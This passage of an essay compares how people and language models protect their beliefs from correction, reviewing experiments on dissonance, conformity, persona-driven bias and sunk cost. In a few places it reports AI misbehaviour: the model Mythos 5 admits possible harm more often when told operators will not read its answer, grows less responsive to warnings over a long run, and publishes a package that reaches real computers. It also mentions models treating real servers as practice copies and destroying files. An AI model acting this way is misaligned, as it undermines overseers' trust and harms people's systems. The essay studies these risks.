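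Training a model to resist manipulation could easily make it reject true corrections too. Huang and colleagues didn't test for this when they trained GPT-4o mini to resist persuasion. Suppose a model receives ten true corrections and ten false ones. Before training, it accepts nine of the true ones and six of the false ones. Afterwards, it accepts one true correction and no false ones. In a test with only false corrections, its resistance would rise from 40% to 100%. On the full set, its correct decisions would fall from 13 to 11, and it would be much harder to correct. To prevent and detect this, developers would have to include true corrections in both the training and the test, and make them as similar as possible to the manipulative messages, so that the model can't pass by rejecting anyone who disagrees with it.

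## Which parts of human self-sealing are specific to humans?

People who accept a correction may have to admit that they were foolish, fall out with friends or accept that years of effort were wasted. A language model doesn't obviously face any of these consequences. Researchers have still found models behaving as if they did, but in many of these cases the model may only be imitating people or continuing the text in its context.

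### Discomfort at inconsistency

People may change a belief to relieve cognitive dissonance. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) tested whether GPT-4o behaves similarly. They had it write an essay praising or criticizing Vladimir Putin, or a control essay about a statistical curve. Then they announced an unrelated task, told the model not to base its answers on the essay, and asked it to rate Putin on four seven-point scales.

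In the first study, with 150 conversations, the model rated Putin higher after praising him and lower after criticizing him. In half of the second study's 900 conversations, the researchers ordered the model to write a particular essay. In the other half, they told it that it could choose freely but that one kind of essay would be more useful to them. The table gives the model's average rating of Putin, in standard deviations above or below the overall average.

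| Essay | Ordered to write it | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| Praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| Control | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| Criticizing Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |

The gap between the top and bottom rows was about a third wider when the model had a choice. Harvard Gazette's *Can AI be as irrational as we are?* (2025) reports a gap of 1.5 points in the model's ratings of Putin's overall leadership when it could choose.

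Any text in a model's context can influence what it writes next, so the basic shift was not surprising. But Lehr and colleagues argued that this influence should not depend on choice. Theories of dissonance explain the role of choice by a person's sense of self, since someone who acts under orders can attribute the act to whoever gave them. Lehr and colleagues therefore concluded that GPT-4o has something that functions like a self. They also checked whether the model had written better essays when it could choose, but essay quality did not explain the difference.

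In *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* (2025), Cummins, Elson and Hussey repeated the first study three times, with the user's message supplying the essay in some conversations. The model's ratings moved toward the essay's position whoever had written it. They concluded that the shift doesn't require dissonance, because a model can't need to justify an essay it didn't write. Lehr and colleagues answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025) that they had claimed only that GPT-4o mimics dissonance, not that it is sentient, and that new data invalidate the criticism.

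Cummins and colleagues did not repeat the second study, so their experiment explains the basic shift but not the effect of choice. They explain that effect with the general point that small changes in wording often have large and puzzling effects on models. Researchers could test this by telling the model it may choose an essay and then showing it one the user wrote. If the wording still widened the gap, the effect of choice wouldn't require a self either.

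It is also uncertain whether choice has this effect on people. *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024), the large replication described earlier, found no significant effect of choice among its 4,898 participants. The experiment it was based on had found a very large effect, but with only ten people in each group. Unless the way the laboratories ran the replication hid a real effect, GPT-4o behaved more like the people described in psychology textbooks, many of which were presumably in its training text, than like the participants in the largest test.

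The basic shift may have a simpler cause that people and models share. Porot and Mandelbaum describe research in which people became more inclined to believe claims, including "The Earth is a perfect square", after merely seeing them repeatedly. Arguments that a person or model has just read or written could influence the next answer without any feeling of discomfort.

### A group that punishes dissent

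Models may recognize other famous experiments. In Solomon Asch's studies of conformity, participants said which of several lines matched a reference line after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. About a third of participants went along with the group. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave language models a version of this task with five scripted peers. Some prompts called it a replication of Asch's experiment, and others called it only a group task.

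Without the label, none of the three models followed the group at a rate clearly above zero. With the label, the open model gpt-oss-120B gave the group's wrong answer 83% of the time, while the two Llama models hardly changed. In some answers, gpt-oss-120B identified the correct line and then wrote that it would follow the group. When Bose replaced the lines with invented symbols but kept the label, the model's rate fell to 39%. Its behavior looks much more like playing the part of a participant than yielding to pressure.

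Models do follow their peers in some other settings. BenchForm, a study Bose cites, found substantial conformity on reasoning questions, where a model might reasonably treat the majority's answer as a clue. But the scripted peers in Bose's experiment could not punish the model. Someone who leaves a closed religious community may lose their family, and these experiments contain nothing comparable.

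For AI systems, the closest equivalent to such punishment is lower ratings from raters who prefer agreeable answers. But the sycophancy this encourages usually works against self-sealing, because a sycophantic model tends to give in to the person it is talking to, while a member of a closed group defends the views of absent friends against that person.

### Political personas

Developers and users can also give a model an identity by describing one in the prompt. Dash, Reymond and colleagues (2026) assigned eight personas, some of them political, to eight models in *Persona-Assigned Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Motivated Reasoning*. Models with personas were up to 9% worse at telling true headlines from false ones than the same models without them. Models with political personas were up to 90% more likely to interpret figures about gun control correctly when the right answer suited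 the persona's politics. A 90% increase would mean, for example, getting 76% of those cases right compared with 40% of the cases where the answer didn't suit the persona. Prompts meant to reduce the bias had little effect.

This resembles the pattern that Dan Kahan attributed to people protecting their place in a group. But the model has no friends to lose, and its persona is only a description in its prompt that will be gone in the next conversation. A model told to be a conservative or a liberal may instead misread a table because it predicts that such a person would misread it.

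The debiasing prompts failed, but that doesn't show whether the model was imitating a partisan. An actor playing a biased juror keeps playing the part when another character tells the juror to be fair, and real people don't become fairer just because someone tells them to. A better test would remove the persona after the model had answered, leave its reasoning in place, and ask again what the table shows. If the model corrected itself immediately, that would suggest it had been playing a role. If it kept defending the answer, the role would have caused a mistake that persisted without the persona.

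Bose's results give some support to the imitation explanation. When he described Llama 3.3 70B as someone who "values group harmony highly" and named the experiment, it followed the group 46% of the time on the original task but only 4% with invented symbols. It seems to have known how an agreeable person behaves in Asch's experiment without becoming generally agreeable. The comparison is imperfect because the Llama models also made more mistakes on the symbols when they answered alone. Bose adds that such a description is close to an instruction to conform.

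Someone who relies on the model's reading of a table is misled either way, but the remedy differs because a user can delete a persona in a second.

### A reputation to protect

People sometimes defend a claim in public because backing down would embarrass them. In related work, Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, repeated four studies of political reasoning on ten models without personas. In one of the original studies, people read about a 2007 energy law, and those told that they would later have to justify their party affiliation agreed with their party more than a control group did.

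The models mostly didn't reproduce the human pattern. In the energy study, seven models answered enough questions for a comparison, and only two produced results that correlated significantly with the human results. None of the correlations in the four studies was strong. But a model without a persona has no party to defend when it is warned that it will have to justify its party. Together with the work on personas, this suggests that human-like political bias depends largely on the identity in the prompt, although the two groups of researchers used different tasks.

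Models can change their answers depending on who will read them. In Anthropic's experiments, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm about twice as often when researchers told it that its operators wouldn't read the answer. A person protecting their reputation might do the same, but so might a model that had learned in training that such admissions lowered its score. No experiment seems to have tested whether a model defends a mistake harder after committing to it in front of an audience that will remember.

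### A life invested in the belief

Dorothy Martin's followers had given up jobs and possessions before the flood failed to come. A milder form of this pressure is the sunk cost effect, in which people continue a failing project because of what they have already spent on it. Bose described failing projects to gpt-oss-120B, with and without a sentence about earlier investment. Including the sentence changed the share of decisions to continue by at most two percentage points, even when he named the experiment or added a persona. In people, the effect is usually about 35 points. Bose also cites Antonio Pagliaro's study of eight models, which found weak or negligible sunk cost effects.

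The descriptions made the decision easy by stating that continuing had poor prospects and that abandoning the project was more cost-effective. The model had also only read about the investment. During its long cybersecurity run, Mythos 5 became less responsive to warnings as its own work accumulated, which looks more like the human effect. To test whether effort matters, researchers could give one copy of a model a hundred steps of its own work and another copy the same steps labeled as someone else's. If both were equally reluctant to stop, the cause would be the text rather than any sense of having invested in it.

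### Do models have beliefs to seal?

One objection to the whole comparison is that a language model only predicts text, so it has no beliefs to seal. On this view, a model that writes "the server is a practice copy" no more believes this than a printed page would.

Hussain, Mata and Wulff argue in *A rebuttal of two common deflationary stances against LLM cognition* that people who call models "just" next-word predictors rarely say which capacity the models lack. Describing how a system produces its output doesn't by itself rule out that it has beliefs, since brains can also be described mechanically.

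Porot and Mandelbaum define a human belief as a state that perception and other thoughts produce and that guides inference and action. They say it is an empirical question whether anything in the mind fits this definition closely enough to count. Sokol and colleagues take a similar approach to models, asking only whether a model endorses a claim, gives reasons for it and draws inferences from it. This avoids the question of whether the model understands or experiences anything. It is also enough for most safety purposes, since a model with a stable tendency to treat real servers as practice copies will destroy files whether or not we call that tendency a belief.

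Some models do have such tendencies. Sokol and colleagues cite a finding by Moore and others that models answer simple factual questions fairly consistently across rewordings and translations, but are less consistent on controversial topics. When Slocum and colleagues implanted a false oven temperature in a model, the error also carried over into the model's other work.

Other results fit the objection better. The false law of gravity from the same experiments persisted in some tasks but not in others. Sokol and colleagues also describe a study by Kim and Thorne in which models sometimes protected central facts but often treated every claim as equally easy to revise. If a small change in a question reverses the answer, it is hard to say which answer the model believes.

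In their experiments, Sokol and colleagues noticed that models held on to a fact while they could answer the arguments against it and gave it up when they couldn't. This suggests that the models' beliefs lack a protection that people's beliefs may have. It doesn't suggest that the models have no beliefs, because someone who stops believing something after losing an argument must have believed it before.

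According to Porot and Mandelbaum, people have defenses that protect their view of themselves. Developers train models to describe themselves in particular ways, so researchers could look for a similar defense in models. They could implant two equally plausible false facts, one about the model itself and one about an unrelated subject, using the same number of documents for each, and then argue equally well against both. If the model were harder to talk out of the fact about itself, it would have something like this protection.

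### What researchers can do with a model but not with a person

Researchers can restart a model from an earlier point in a run, as Anthropic did when it resampled the 2026 incidents. They can also interrupt a copy at any step, question it and discard it without affecting the original run. A psychologist can't return a believer to the time before she first heard a prophecy, and asking her whether she might be wrong can change what she does next.

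Researchers can partly read a model's internal activity, for instance with probes. Nobody yet has comparable access to a person's brain activity to check whether they are sincere, so models may be better subjects than people for studying how a rationalization forms.

Developers can also change a current model's weights without its agreement, however firmly it would defend the error in conversation. A person has to take part in changing her own mind, and she can end the discussion. One of the main obstacles to correcting people therefore doesn't apply to models, but this helps only with errors that developers have noticed. Rewinding a model also doesn't undo what it has already done. The package that Mythos 5 published had reached real computers before anyone replayed the run.

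### Copies that share an error

The same ease of copying makes agreement among models less informative than agreement among people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one program in ten has a serious flaw, and that a reviewer misses the flaw 20% of the time but never objects to a sound program. Approval from one reviewer lowers the chance that a program is flawed from 10% to about 2.2%. Approval from five independent reviewers lowers it to about 1 in 28,000.

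Now suppose the five reviewers are copies of one model. Each still overlooks 20% of flaws, but 15% of flaws are of a kind that every copy overlooks. After five approvals, the chance that the program is flawed is still about 1.6%. Five approvals look impressive, but the four extra reviews have added very little.

A fresh copy of a model can catch a mistake that built up in one context, as the fresh copies of Mythos 5 did, but it is a poor check on an error in the weights, which all the copies share. A different company's model may help, but perhaps less than it seems, since Chen and colleagues found that the judgments of eight models were much closer to one another than to people's.

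People also share mistakes, especially if they had the same teachers or read the same newspapers. But their lives differ in other ways, and a mistaken teacher reaches a limited number of students, most of whom have other teachers too. A model that grades its successor's training can pass on an error in a single round, and every copy of the successor will then have it. Corrections can spread just as fast, because developers who have repaired the weights can replace all the copies they control, whereas a newspaper's readers may miss a printed correction.

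### Absent now, or impossible?

Most of the human pressures toward self-sealing seem weak or untested in current models, but nothing about learning from data rules them out. The table lists conditions that could plausibly produce a counterpart to each in a model.

| In people | What could produce a counterpart in an AI system |
|---|---|
| Discomfort at inconsistency | Training that rewards a system for agreeing with its own earlier answers |
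| A reputation to protect | A lasting public record that determines which tasks the system gets |
| A group that punishes dissent | Other AI systems that grade its work and mark down disagreement |
| A life invested in the belief | Long projects that the system can abandon only by losing reward or resources |

None of these requires the system to feel anything. A system trained to agree with its earlier answers might defend a mistake as stubbornly as an embarrassed person, because admitting mistakes had lowered its score. Experiments on answers and actions can't settle whether any learned system could feel dissonance.

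Developers can now rewind and retrain a model because they keep its weights and the records of its work, but these advantages aren't permanent. If a system kept learning separately in thousands of places, its copies would become different from one another, and developers would have no single version to repair. If a company publishes a model's weights, anyone can keep running the old version after the company corrects its own.
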